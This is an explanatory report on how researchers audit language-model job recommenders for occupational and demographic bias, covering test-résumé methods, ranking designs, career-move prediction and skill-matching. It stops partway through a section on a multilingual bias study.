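# Auditing AI job recommenders for occupational bias with test résumés from different fields

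## How language models recommend jobs and how test résumés probe them

A job recommender takes a résumé and returns a ranked list of jobs. Job boards have run such systems for years, and people now paste their résumés into chatbots such as ChatGPT and ask what work would suit them. Many of these tools use large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. The résumé gives the model only a few job titles, some duties and dates, a list of skills, and perhaps a line about hobbies.

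Researchers can test a recommender by submitting a résumé for a fictional nurse or electrician, changing a single detail, submitting it again and comparing the two lists of recommended jobs. They can check for three faults: the recommender may favour the candidate's current field too much, misjudge how qualified the candidate is, or react to parts of the résumé that are irrelevant to the job. With test résumés from healthcare, sales, data analysis, the skilled trades and politics, they can also see whether these faults affect some occupations more than others. No known study covers all five fields and all three faults, so the evidence comes from studies that each cover a part.

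### Who uses these tools

Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring differ by a factor of about three. In December 2025, the American human-resources (HR) association SHRM surveyed 1,908 HR professionals and found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. A SHRM (2026) forum recap lists résumé screening and candidate matching among the common uses. Bramwell (2026), in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, reported a poll of 1,000 hiring managers for the résumé company Resume Genius, in which 79% said their companies use AI somewhere in hiring. Company size may explain some of the gap, since SHRM found that 60% of extra-large organisations used AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. Neither survey separates language models from other kinds of AI.

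In a survey by the job board ZipRecruiter from the first quarter of 2026, *AI-Powered Job Seekers Are Twice as Likely to Land an Offer*, 92% of job seekers with graduate degrees used AI in their search, compared with 60% of high-school graduates. Fortune (2026) reported a worldwide LinkedIn survey in which a majority of applicants had used AI in their job search or planned to. These figures include drafting résumés and practising for interviews, so the share who ask a model which jobs to apply for is presumably smaller. Applicants and recruiters are both under strong pressure to automate. *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) cites figures from the recruiting firm Ashby showing that recruiters now process roughly 291 applications per hire, compared with about 100 in early 2021.

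Some recommenders already run at scale. The job board Indeed's "Invite to Apply" feature recommends jobs to people based on their résumés and profiles. OpenAI says its GPT models improved the feature's explanations of why a job fits. In May 2026, Indeed also launched an app inside ChatGPT that returns personalised listings, according to Tech Newsday's *Indeed integrates job search into ChatGPT with new in-app experience* (2026). Products like these complicate an audit because a language model may write the explanation for a match that another program picked.

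### From a résumé to a list of jobs

The simplest recommender is a chatbot and a prompt. The user pastes in a résumé and asks for, say, ten suitable jobs. The model splits the text into short pieces called tokens, computes a probability for each token that could come next, adds one and repeats until the list is complete. The job titles it produces reflect patterns in its training text about what people with similar histories do. Unless the chatbot also searches the web or a job board, it doesn't check the list against real vacancies. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same résumé can produce a different list on a second try (the repeat-run variation). Users can still find the experience good. Schwartz (2026), in *I let ChatGPT rewrite my resume and chase down potential jobs*, compared it to having a personal recruiter.

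A job board with a hundred thousand open postings can't cheaply run a large language model over all of them for every visitor. It retrieves a shortlist first and ranks it afterwards. Erol, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Synapse*, describe a research system of this kind, which works as follows:

1. A small language model turns each of about 120,000 LinkedIn postings into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
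2. The same model turns the résumé into an embedding, after the software has joined sections such as experience, education and skills into one text.
3. The software compares the résumé's embedding *r* with each posting's embedding *j* by their cosine similarity, (*r* · *j*) / (|*r*| |*j*|). The value is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The 25 postings with the highest values go through to the next step.
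4. Slower and more careful methods put those 25 in order. One of them gives a language model the résumé and two postings and asks which posting fits better.

Erol and colleagues first asked the model to give each résumé and posting a numerical score. This failed even with a scoring guide and worked examples, so they had the model compare two postings in the last step instead. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model, so newer ones may do better. Combining several ranking methods raised the quality of the top ten results from 0.54 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order. However, they tested this on only ten people's job applications over three months, counting offers and interviews as signs of a good match.

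For an audit, the most important feature of this design is that the language model in the last step never receives postings outside the first 25. Suppose a nurse could run the operations of a clinic, but her résumé uses ward vocabulary while the advertisement for that job uses management terms. If the two texts aren't similar enough, the model won't receive the posting and can't recommend it, however well it assesses the postings it does receive. Erol and colleagues also warn that similarity can let through jobs whose requirements the candidate doesn't meet, such as a certificate or a level of seniority, and can mix up jobs that read alike but need different people.

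Wording strongly affects these scores. In another experiment, Erol and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 résumés over five rounds, keeping the versions that best matched a set of target postings. The median match score rose by 62%. They report no check that the rewritten résumés still described the same careers, so embellishment may account for some of the gain. Even so, when someone alters a test résumé, any change in phrasing is likely to affect the result along with the intended change.

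### Recommenders and screeners

A résumé screener works in the other direction, scoring or ranking the résumés submitted for one job. In their research survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) divide automated hiring into sourcing, screening, selection and evaluation. They place both recommending openings to job seekers and ranking candidates for openings under sourcing, but note that employers may also use candidate-ranking tools for screening.

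Most published audits of language models in hiring focus on screening applicants. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked fourteen models for a "yes" or "no" on whether an applicant should get a phone interview. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) had models rate applicants for teaching posts. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) ranked invented candidates against job descriptions. All three studies varied signals of demographic groups, such as names, but did not vary the candidate's occupation.

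Findings like these are only indirect evidence about recommenders. The evidence is strongest where screeners and recommenders use the same calculation, as when Yashwant and colleagues rank candidates by cosine similarity and *Synapse* retrieves postings the same way. But even the same score can have different effects. If a hobby lowers a candidate's score equally for every job, she falls behind other applicants in a screener, but a recommender still gives her the same list because the order of the jobs hasn't changed. The evidence is weaker still for a chatbot that writes its list freely, since a yes-or-no question about one job can't show which jobs the chatbot would have left out. An omitted job is also harder for the person affected to notice than a rejection, since a rejected applicant at least knows that she applied.

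### The correspondence experiment

The method behind all these audits is older than language models. A correspondence experiment sends out applications that are alike in all but one feature and compares the responses. The best-known example is a study of American employers that the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004 as *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*

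They started with real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and swapped schools and employers between Boston and Chicago so that no résumé belonged to an actual person. They sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker pool, and widened the gap by adding details such as certificates, computer skills or volunteering to the stronger ones. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service, typically sending two strong and two weak résumés to each. Within each pair, they randomly assigned a distinctively White name to one résumé and a distinctively African-American name to the other.

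Résumés with White names led to interview callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for résumés with African-American names (2,435 résumés in each group). At these rates, White applicants would need to send about ten résumés to get one callback, and African-American applicants about fifteen. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a White name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience would. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American names, an increase that chance could easily produce.

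The study can attribute the difference in outcomes to the name, which an ordinary survey of workers could not do. In a survey, a White and a Black worker who look alike to the researcher may differ in ways the employer can see, and those differences could explain the outcome. In the experiment, the researchers wrote everything the employer saw and assigned the names at random. Experience, education and layout were therefore about the same for both groups, so the name was the only systematic difference.

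Employers might infer social class as well as race from an applicant's name, so Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callback rates with the education of mothers who gave their children those names, and found little relationship. They also list limits that no control could remove. A callback is only the first step towards a job offer, and newspaper advertisements are only one way of finding work.

An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice, but a language model that handles each request separately has no memory of earlier ones. A tester can therefore submit a base résumé and a variant that differs in one line. Any difference between the two lists of recommended jobs comes either from that line or from variation between runs, which the tester can measure by submitting the base résumé several times. If adding "chess" changes the list, the tester knows that the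 word had an effect but not why. The model may have treated it as a sign of analytical skill or of social class.

### Occupational bias and its three faults

Occupational bias is a systematic error in recommendations that depends on the candidate's field and that the candidate's qualifications and wishes do not justify. The last condition matters, because most people do look for work close to what they already do, and a list full of familiar jobs may be exactly right for them. The three faults are easiest to see in examples:

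- A nurse who has also managed budgets and trained staff asks for work away from patient care, and every job on her list is a nursing job.
- An electrician with a master's licence, which qualifies her to run jobs and supervise others, gets a list of helper and apprentice positions.
- A salesperson adds "chess" under hobbies, and a different set of jobs comes back.

One such case proves little about occupational bias. The electrician's list might be a fluke, or the recommender might underrate everyone equally, which is a fault but not an occupational bias. Showing occupational bias requires a comparison between fields. For example, the recommender might place electricians below their level more often than nurses or data analysts, or hobbies on a résumé might change the recommended jobs for salespeople but not for political staff.

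Bertrand and Mullainathan could change the name on a résumé and leave the rest as it was, but a tester can't turn a nurse into an electrician that way, because the training, duties and employers all change with the field. Comparisons between fields are therefore comparisons between unlike résumés, and as in an ordinary survey, any of those other differences could explain the result. The clean causal evidence comes from changes within a field, such as adding a licence, a hobby or a stated wish to leave. A tester can then compare the effect of the same kind of change across fields.

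### Why these five fields

The five fields differ in whether the law requires a licence, how standard the job titles are, and how easy the skills are to describe on a résumé. These differences should affect how well a recommender handles each field.

| Field | Example | Licence | Job titles | Skills in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Registered nurse | Required | Standard | Fairly easy: procedures, certificates |
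| Sales | Account executive | Rarely needed | Vary by company | Mixed: clear results, vague methods |
| Data analysis | Data analyst | None | Overlap heavily | Easy: named software and methods |
| Skilled trades | Electrician | Required in many places | Fairly standard | Hard: much of the skill is manual |
| Politics | Legislative aide | None | Vary by office and campaign | Hard: judgement, contacts |

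Comparing résumés from different fields gives a tester some evidence about what causes a recommender's errors. Nurses and electricians both work under licensing rules, but a nurse's résumé usually includes more detail about her skills. If a recommender places nurses at the right level and electricians too low, thin descriptions are more likely to be the cause than a failure to interpret licences. Data analysts and salespeople allow a similar comparison without licensing as a factor. *Synapse*, by Erol and colleagues, lists inconsistent job titles among the things that make matching hard, so titles may cause errors too. A job on a political campaign usually reveals the applicant's party, so a model that appears to be reacting to her occupation may be reacting to her politics. Five fields are too few to separate all these influences confidently, but comparing them can rule out some explanations.

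A tester also needs a rule for separating one field from another. In an audit, a candidate's current field is the occupational group of their latest job, taken from a standard classification. The two obvious sources are O\*NET, the American public database of occupations and the skills they need, and ESCO, its European counterpart. Some recommenders use these databases directly. For example, CareerBERT, cited in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), matches résumés to ESCO occupations.

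The choice of classification affects the result. If a nurse's list includes "clinical data coordinator", one scheme may count that job as healthcare and another as data work, which changes her own-field share (the fraction of recommended jobs in her current field). Politics is the hardest field to classify because the American system that O\*NET follows has no major group for political work and puts legislators under management. For a legislative aide, the tester will have to define the field by hand and publish the definition with the results.

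## Whether recommendations should follow past jobs or transferable skills

Suppose a job recommender gives a nurse ten jobs, and nine of them are in nursing. Whether that is a fault depends on what recommendations are for. If they should follow past jobs, a good recommender predicts the job a person will take, or at least one that will get her an interview. Most nurses who change jobs take another nursing job, so a list of mostly nursing jobs is accurate. If recommendations should follow transferable skills, a good recommender finds jobs that fit a person's skills, even if few people have made that move before. By that standard, only the tenth job helps the nurse, because she could have found the nine nursing jobs herself.

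An auditor has to decide whether recommendations should follow past jobs, transferable skills, or some mixture of the two before calling any list biased, because the same ten jobs can pass under one standard and fail under the other.

### The case for following past moves

An advantage of predicting a person's next job is that auditors can check whether the job she later took was near the top of her list. Fit is much harder to check, because nobody observes how a nurse would have done in a job she never had. The past moves of thousands of nurses also reflect things that no résumé contains, such as which employers will hire them, how much retraining a move takes and whether the new salary covers the rent. Unrealistic suggestions waste applicants' time on applications that were never going to succeed.

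How strongly a recommender should favour a person's current field depends on how often people leave that field. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job board's research arm, followed more than 35 million American profiles from 2022 to 2024. About 2.6% of users started a new job each month, and 64% of those changed occupation. Learning News reports almost the same share, 63%, for job switchers in the UK. But only 28% of nurses who switched jobs left nursing, compared with an average of 69% across occupations on the same measure and 91% in hospitality and tourism.

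If a recommender's lists matched these rates, about four in ten jobs shown to a typical job switcher would be in her current occupation, and about seven in ten for a nurse. Nine in ten is therefore high for a nurse, even compared with past moves. A recommender that ranks vacancies only by how likely the person is to move to them will tend to overshoot like this. If every nursing vacancy is slightly more likely than every other vacancy, all ten recommendations will be for nursing jobs, even though more than a quarter of nurses who switch jobs move to another occupation.

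These rates are rough, partly because people who stay in one job for decades rarely search on Indeed, so the profiles probably overstate how much the whole workforce moves. The categories are also broad. Four in five chief nursing officers left nursing when they changed jobs, while 93% of family nurse practitioners stayed in it. Many of those officers may have gone on to run other parts of a hospital, which few people would consider a career change.

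### Predicting the next occupation

Economists have long tried to predict a worker's next occupation from her earlier ones. Athey, Brunborg and colleagues (2024), in *LABOR-LLM*, treated the problem as one of predicting the next words in a text. Their models are old by now, but the method shows clearly what such a prediction consists of:

1. They took three American surveys that had interviewed the same people repeatedly over many years, about 52,500 people in all.
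2. They wrote each person's record out as text resembling a résumé, with gender, ethnicity, region, education and the occupation at each interview.
3. They fine-tuned Llama-2, an open language model from Meta, which means that they continued its training on these texts.
4. To predict an occupation, they cut the text off just before it and had the model compute the probability of each possible title. The probability of "registered nurse" is the probability that "registered" comes next, multiplied by the probability that "nurse" follows "registered".

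The model assigned a probability to each of 335 possible answers, including unemployment and full-time education. Athey and colleagues scored it by perplexity, exp(−average of log *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the person did next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a guess among eight equally likely occupations. Giving all 335 answers equal probability would score 335.

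The fine-tuned model scored between 6.4 and 8.4 on the three surveys, where lower is better. A simple table of how often people moved from each occupation to every other scored between 10 and 15. Llama-2 without fine-tuning scored 362 on the largest survey, worse than blind guessing, partly because it gave probability to job titles that weren't on the list. Newer models are far more capable, but this result is a reason not to assume that a chatbot's plausible list of next jobs matches how often people make those moves.

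Much of the model's accuracy came from the 51% to 57% of survey records in which the person's occupation was the same as at the previous interview. The model's perplexity rose to between 23 and 36 for people who had changed occupation, so its predictions are weakest for the people most likely to want advice. But the model does more than repeat the current job. Its predictions improved when the text included ten past entries instead of five, and its largest gains over an earlier system came disproportionately from moves between occupations that need different skills.

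Including gender also improved the model's predictions. When Athey and colleagues assigned people a gender at random, perplexity on the largest survey rose from 8.2 to 9.2. Men and women with the same work history had gone on to different jobs, and the model had learned this pattern. This is a serious problem for the past-moves view, because a recommender judged only on accuracy does better by recommending different jobs to men and women.

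A more recent method has the model write a reason before it makes a prediction. In *On Reasoning Behind Next Occupation Recommendation*, Dong, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 predict each worker's next occupation several times and explain each prediction. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 3,646 explanations from correct predictions, then trained it further to prefer explanations that had led to right answers over ones that had led to wrong answers. On 1,000 other American white-collar workers, the model named the exact next occupation 31.4% of the time, compared with 23.9% for GPT-4.1 without extra training and 25.3% for a conventional recommender that learns from sequences of occupations. Giving partial credit for closely related occupations raised the best score only to 36.5%.

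Each explanation is meant to summarise what the worker wants, but the model infers this from her history. In a separate test on 300 workers, Dong and colleagues found that the trained predictor was right 95% of the time when given explanations kept from successful attempts, and 66% of the time when given explanations generated from the history alone. The explanations from successful attempts may have given the answer away, because those attempts had already hit on the right occupation. The higher figure therefore may not show that a person's next job is easy to predict once her motives are known.

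Predictors also need enough examples of each kind of career. *Toward more realistic career path prediction* (Senger, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with simpler methods at ranking 3,039 ESCO occupations. The simpler methods usually did better. On 100,000 résumés from unemployed people in Germany, every method did well on the common categories but scored close to zero for plant and machine operators. Legislative aides are rare in almost any collection of résumés, so a recommender that relies on past job moves probably has the least data on careers in politics.

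### RecruitBench and interviews as the yardstick

An interview reflects a judgement of suitability more directly than a job move does, because an employer has to decide that the candidate is worth the time. *RecruitBench* (Sood, 2026) is a test built from such decisions. Professional recruiters had put forward 1,594 candidates for 18 openings at startups, and 496 (31%) reached an interview. The rate ranged from 12% to 53% across openings. Because recruiters had already selected these candidates, nearly all looked plausible. The test therefore measures how well a model makes fine distinctions, and provides little evidence of whether it can reject someone who is obviously unsuitable.

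Sood measured success mainly by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the method gave a randomly chosen candidate who got an interview a higher score than a randomly chosen candidate who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Similarity of wording between résumé and job | 0.483 |
| Best keyword method | 0.545 |
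| GPT-5.2 with the résumé and job description | 0.620 |
| The same, plus similar candidates whom the company had accepted | 0.630 |
| The same as GPT-5.2 alone, plus a profile of the hiring manager | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.2 with both additions | 0.685 |

The best method would put the right candidate first in about 69 pairs out of 100, compared with 55 for the keyword method. The language models clearly captured information that keywords missed. But only about 142 of the 470 candidates in the test set reached an interview, so the small gain from adding accepted candidates could be chance. Sood also calculated AUC across all 18 jobs together, so a method can raise its AUC by giving higher scores to everyone who applied for a less selective job. The hiring manager's profile may well reveal how selective the company is, so some of the improvement may come from judging the jobs better rather than the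 candidates.

In a second task, closer to what a recommender does, the model scored a pool of jobs for one résumé. When GPT-5.2 scored all 18 jobs in a single prompt, its AUC was 0.483, no better than chance. Splitting the jobs into groups of six raised the AUC to 0.567. The share of known good matches that scored at least 7 out of 10, the threshold for displaying a job, rose from 24% to 51%. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so current models may handle long prompts better. Even so, a poor list may be due more to the number of jobs in each prompt than to any bias towards a field.

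RecruitBench has as many résumé–job pairs as candidates, so for most people it presumably contains the outcome for one job and nothing about the other 17. If the model recommends a job that no recruiter had considered them for, the data can't show that the suggestion was good.

Sood added 26 invented résumés, which a language model wrote to fit real job descriptions. Each should score within a set range: 8.5 to 10 for a perfect match, 3.5 to 6 for someone moving from finance into software engineering, and 3 to 5.5 for a director applying for a job without management duties. Seven of the résumés are deliberately misleading, for example because they list dozens of skills without evidence.

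Sood set these ranges using what the paper calls predefined business logic, so they reflect a policy about career changers rather than evidence of how career changers perform. A career changer who is scored as intended gets at most 6, but a job needs a 7 to be displayed, so a recommender that passes this part of the test would never show her the job she wants to move into.

All four screening methods that used GPT-5.2 rejected all seven misleading résumés. In the job-ranking task, scores fell within the intended ranges only 34% of the time with the single prompt and 41% with groups of six. The paper's appendix describes each of the 26 cases but does not give their individual scores, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-5.2 rated the career changer as intended or even more harshly.

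### The case for following skills

Past job moves reflect the information and opportunities people had. A nurse who has never heard of clinical informatics won't apply for a job in it, and a predictor trained on the careers of nurses like her won't recommend it to other nurses. This matters most when an occupation is shrinking, because the usual next job may be shrinking too. A recommender that sends everyone to that job doesn't help its users, even if it predicts past moves accurately.

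In *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways*, Dawson, Williams and Rizoiu (2020) tried to measure directly how well the skills of one occupation fit another. They used eight million Australian job advertisements from 2012 to 2020, from which a data company had extracted the skills each employer asked for. The example below uses invented numbers to show the three steps of their calculation.

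The first step finds the skills that matter in each advertisement. It divides a skill's share of the skills in the advertisement by its share of skill mentions across all advertisements. If wound care is one of ten skills in an advertisement (10%) and makes up 0.1% of all mentions, the result is 100. If communication is one of 30 skills (3.3%) but makes up 5% of all mentions, the result is 0.67. A skill counts as important when the result is at least 1, so wound care counts and communication doesn't.

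The second step compares two skills:

θ(*a*, *b*) = advertisements where both are important / the larger of the two skills' own totals

If wound care is important in 600 advertisements, patient assessment in 1,000 and both in 500, then θ is 500 / 1,000 = 0.5. Two skills that always appear together score 1.

The third step compares two occupations. It pairs every skill in one occupation with every skill in the other and takes the weighted average of θ over all the pairs:

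Θ(*A*, *B*) = Σ *w*(*a*) *w*(*b*) θ(*a*, *b*) / Σ *w*(*a*) *w*(*b*)

The weight *w* of a skill is the average of its first-step results across the occupation's advertisements, so specialised skills count for much more than common ones.

Dawson and colleagues point out that θ measures whether employers want two skills together, not whether one can replace the other, which makes it awkward to use for career advice. For example, two rival hospital record systems may almost never appear in the same job advertisement, so they get a low score, even though a nurse who has used one could probably learn the other in a week.

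### Why some moves are easier in one direction

The similarity between two occupations is the same in both directions, but moving one way is often harder than moving the other. Dawson and colleagues therefore combined similarity with other features, including the education, experience and pay typical of each occupation. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups, to distinguish 2,999 real job changes in an Australian household survey from false ones. For each real change, they created a false one with the same starting occupation and a random destination.

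The predictions were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Similarity alone reached 73%, and the other information without similarity reached 74%. In the resulting map, the likelihood of a move between two jobs depends on its direction. For example, a finance manager is more likely to become an accounting clerk than the other way round. But that easier move is a step down that few finance managers would want. Ease of entry is therefore a poor guide to someone's next job unless the recommender also considers seniority and pay.

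The link between skill similarity and real job moves was also weak. Real moves differed from random ones in skill distance by 0.42 standard deviations, but a third of the real moves were between two jobs in the same occupation, which are easy to tell from random moves. Without them, the difference fell to 0.14, so the two groups overlapped almost completely.

Supporters of following past moves can take this number as proof that skill similarity misses most of what determines which jobs people move to. Supporters of matching on skills can accept the number and reply that people need a recommender because they often don't move to jobs that fit their skills. Both sides expect this number, so it can't resolve their disagreement.

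Matching people to jobs by skill similarity can produce suggestions that few tradespeople would hear from a careers adviser. In one of Dawson and colleagues' examples, the skills of sheet-metal workers are very close to those of industrial designers. The paper presents design as an opportunity for sheet-metal workers, partly because an earlier study had rated it much less likely to be automated. The suggestion may be a bad one, though, if employers insist on a design degree.

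Their example of a domestic cleaner during the first wave of Covid-19 is more convincing. The six most likely moves all led to occupations where job advertisements were falling, but advertisements for the seventh, caring for elderly and disabled people, were increasing. The system then identified skills to learn that matter in the new job and are very different from what a cleaner already does, such as helping patients to wash. Training in ironing and laundry matters less because she probably already knows how to do them. The recommendation depended on likelihood, demand and skills, and no single factor would have produced it.

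### Separating what candidates want from what they can do

Both views leave out the candidate's wishes or guess them from her history. Kan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *De-conflating Preference and Qualification* that most training data make this mistake unavoidable. A hire happens only if the candidate wants the job and the employer finds her qualified. When there is no hire, the data don't show which condition failed or whether she saw the advertisement. A model that learns only from hires can therefore confuse nurses not wanting a job with nurses being unable to get it.

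Their system, JobRec, estimates two numbers for each job: *p*, the probability that the candidate would apply, and *q*, the probability that she meets the employer's requirements. It aims for the highest *p* among jobs where *q* reaches a minimum ε, and ranks jobs by

score = *p* + λ(*q* − ε)

where λ sets how heavily qualification counts. The operator of a job board can thus make the recommender more cautious or more adventurous.

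Kan and colleagues tested JobRec on 5,000 invented candidates and 100 computer-science jobs. Fixed rules generated the labels, which experts then corrected. A model trained only on preferences placed 83% of the jobs candidates would want in its top five, but only 23% of the jobs they were qualified for. JobRec reached 75% and 77%. Separating preferences from qualifications evidently matters, but the evidence is thin. JobRec's qualification results are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 test cases. The candidates' wishes are also invented, and all the candidates work in computer science, where licences hardly matter.

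The formula is a problem for licensed work because a strong preference can make up for a very low chance of being hired. Since λε is the same for every job, the order of the list depends only on *p* + λ*q*. With λ = 1, a job that the candidate badly wants but almost certainly can't get (*p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.1) has a sum of 1.0 and ranks above a reasonable job (*p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.5) with a sum of 0.9. A recommender for nurses or electricians therefore needs a separate check that removes jobs for which the candidate lacks the required licence.

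### Where the disagreement lies

Recommending jobs by past moves and by transferable skills produces different lists because past moves reflect barriers as well as fitness, while skill similarity alone leaves out licences, pay and preference. The lists would be nearly the same if people were free to move wherever their skills fitted and wanted to do so.

A predictor that learns from completed job moves cannot distinguish people who were kept out of an occupation from people who were never interested in it. In June 2023, for example, 49% of clicks on nursing advertisements came from people working in other occupations (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2023). In the later data on job moves, only 34% of people who switched into a nursing job came from outside nursing. Some gap is expected because clicking is much easier than changing career, but licences and long training also keep interested people out.

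Barriers of that kind are sometimes good reasons not to recommend a job. A salesperson can't start as a nurse next month, whatever her talents. No law stops a nurse from going into sales, but nurses may stay because they like the work, because leaving would waste years of training, because the pay elsewhere is worse, or because employers in other fields don't recognise what they can do. A recommender should help overcome only the last of these, but all four look the same in the data.

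Workers with few options outside their occupation can lose more pay when a few employers dominate the local labour market. The economists Schubert, Stansbury and Taska studied this effect using 16 million résumés. They found that a very high level of employer concentration (the 95th percentile), compared with a typical one, cut wages by about 10% in occupations that people rarely leave, such as registered nursing, and by about 3% in occupations that people often leave, such as bank telling. The study isn't about recommenders, but a recommender that hid workable outside jobs from nurses because few nurses had taken them could help keep nurses from moving into those jobs.

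Matching people to jobs by skills alone also has limits. A nurse's skills are close to those of a midwife or a paramedic, but in many places each of those jobs needs its own licence. Skill similarity also can't show that a job pays a third less or involves the night shifts a nurse is trying to escape. Dawson and colleagues had to add pay, education and experience to their system to address some of these problems, and they trained it on past job moves. In practice, even skills-based recommenders tend to rely partly on past jobs.

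Past job moves predict more reliably than skill similarity, though imperfectly, whether someone who tries a move will succeed. Skill similarity is better for finding moves that few people have tried. Neither shows what a particular candidate wants, so if she has stated a preference, it should outweigh both.

### A nurse who wants to leave nursing

Suppose a registered nurse has worked on a hospital ward for eight years. She has managed a small budget, trained new staff and helped introduce an electronic record system. At the top of her résumé, she writes that she is looking for work outside nursing.

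Without that line, following past moves gives sensible recommendations. About 72% of nurses who switch jobs stay in nursing, so a list with six or seven nursing jobs and a few others would suit most people with her history. With the line, the 72% no longer applies to her, because it describes all nurses who switch and she is in the minority who want to leave. A predictor can account for this by removing nursing and scaling up the other probabilities. If it had given 72% to nursing, 6% to health-service management and 4% to medical sales, dividing by the remaining 28% would raise management to about 21% and medical sales to about 14%.

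That is a reasonable start, but it relies on the least reliable part of the prediction, as LABOR-LLM's high perplexity for people who change occupations shows. The survey texts used to train that model also didn't record what work people wanted. They did include gender, so the model might suggest different occupations to a man and a woman who both want to leave nursing.

Skill similarity doesn't solve her problem either, at least in the form that Dawson and colleagues use. It gives the most weight to specialised skills, and hers are clinical, so the closest occupations will probably be other kinds of patient care, which is much the same work. Moving out of patient care is more likely to depend on budgeting, training and record-keeping, which are common skills that the formula gives less weight. On Dawson and colleagues' map of skills, healthcare lies near the edge and general skills in the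 middle, connecting the specialised fields. A recommender for career changers would need to give those connecting skills more weight.

Separating preference from qualification works best for the nurse. The recommender would first drop the jobs she has ruled out, then check licences and other strict requirements, and then rank the remaining jobs by skills and by how other nurses have fared. The list might include training hospital staff to use record systems, coordinating clinical data, managing a clinic or selling medical equipment.

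Even then, her wish is ambiguous. Some insurers employ registered nurses to review claims. The job doesn't involve treating patients, but it may require a nursing licence, and a classification may count it as nursing. It could be ideal if she is tired of ward work, but a mistake if she wants to leave the profession. A good chatbot could ask her which she means. A recommender that only returns a list can't ask, so it could reasonably include one or two such jobs.

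If a recommender gives a nurse the same list whether or not her résumé says she has decided to leave nursing, that is a fault whether recommendations should follow past jobs or transferable skills. Nurses who have decided to leave make different moves from nurses in general, so the unchanged list is a poor prediction of her next job. It also leaves out the jobs outside nursing that would fit her skills.

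## The view that similar candidates should get similar recommendations

Suppose two nurses give a job recommender the same résumé, except that one is called Emily and the other Daniel. Emily's recommendations include home care and medical reception, while Daniel's include clinic management. A tester can see that something has gone wrong without deciding whether recommendations should follow past jobs or transferable skills. Most published audits of language models in hiring rely on this view and consider a recommender biased if gender, race or nationality changes its advice while the candidate's qualifications stay the same.

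The best argument for the view is that it needs no agreed list of correct jobs. If Daniel and Emily are both ward nurses with eight years' experience, they should get similar recommendations, and nobody has to know whether clinic management suits them. The view also rules out using gender to predict someone's next job, even when gender makes the predictions more accurate, as it does in Athey and colleagues' model.

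Researchers use two versions of this standard. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) apply it to individuals, so that users who differ only in gender or age should get similar recommendations. In *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023) apply it to groups, so that men and women should get about the same mix of jobs. The two versions agree in an experiment with identical résumés, but they can conflict when the recommender serves real users. Most American nurses are women, so a recommender that shows nursing jobs to every nurse will show more of them to women than to men. It fails the group version even though male and female nurses with the same résumé get the same list.

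### Jobs for a laid-off friend

Salinas and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023, on ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and Meta's LLaMA. They told each model that a friend had just lost a job and asked what work the friend should look for in the United States. The prompt gave only two personal details: a pronoun, "he" or "she", and the country the friend might have to go back to. Using two pronouns, 20 nationalities, three wordings and 50 repeats of each combination, they sent each model about 6,000 requests. The answers contained more than 6,000 different job titles, so the researchers used software to group similar ones.

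ChatGPT and LLaMA both suggested assistant, associate and administrative jobs more often to women, and trades such as electrician, plumber and welder more often to men. In two of the three wordings, ChatGPT's probability of suggesting driving, warehouse or delivery work differed by more than 20 percentage points between men and women. LLaMA's largest gender difference was below 10 points.

Nationality could matter even more. In all three wordings, ChatGPT suggested software and engineering jobs for Mexicans in below 15% of its answers. In two of them, it suggested those jobs in over 90% of its answers for every other nationality.

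Some of the effect of mentioning a country may be reasonable. With one prompt wording, ChatGPT suggested retail work in almost every answer when the prompt named no country, but in at most 61% of answers when it named one. Someone who has to leave the country if they don't find a job probably needs an employer who will sponsor a visa, and shops rarely do. But visa sponsorship can't explain why Mexicans got different suggestions from other foreigners in the same position.

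The friend in these prompts has no résumé, so the model has almost no information except gender and nationality. The results show which stereotypes the models defaulted to, but they probably overstate how much a pronoun would change the jobs recommended to an electrician with fifteen years of documented work. Both models are also long out of date.

How a tester groups the suggested jobs affects which kinds of steering the test can detect. The psychologist John Holland sorted vocational interests into six types: realistic (practical, hands-on work), investigative, artistic, social, enterprising and conventional (orderly office work). O\*NET rates occupations on all six. By this classification, the models steered men towards realistic jobs and women towards conventional ones. Grouping jobs this way could reveal small differences spread across dozens of job titles, but it would miss the difference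 if a recommender suggested doctor to men and medical researcher to women, since both jobs are strongly investigative.

### Gender and country together

In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) extended the laid-off-friend test to English, Spanish and German, 25 countries of origin and four sets of pronouns, two of them non-binary. They sent 300,000 prompts to five small open models from the Llama family. A separate language model sorted the suggested jobs into 22 official US job categories, and its labels matched those of human sorters for 87.6% of a sample of 250 titles.

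One of their measures of bias is the distance between the actual shares and equal shares:

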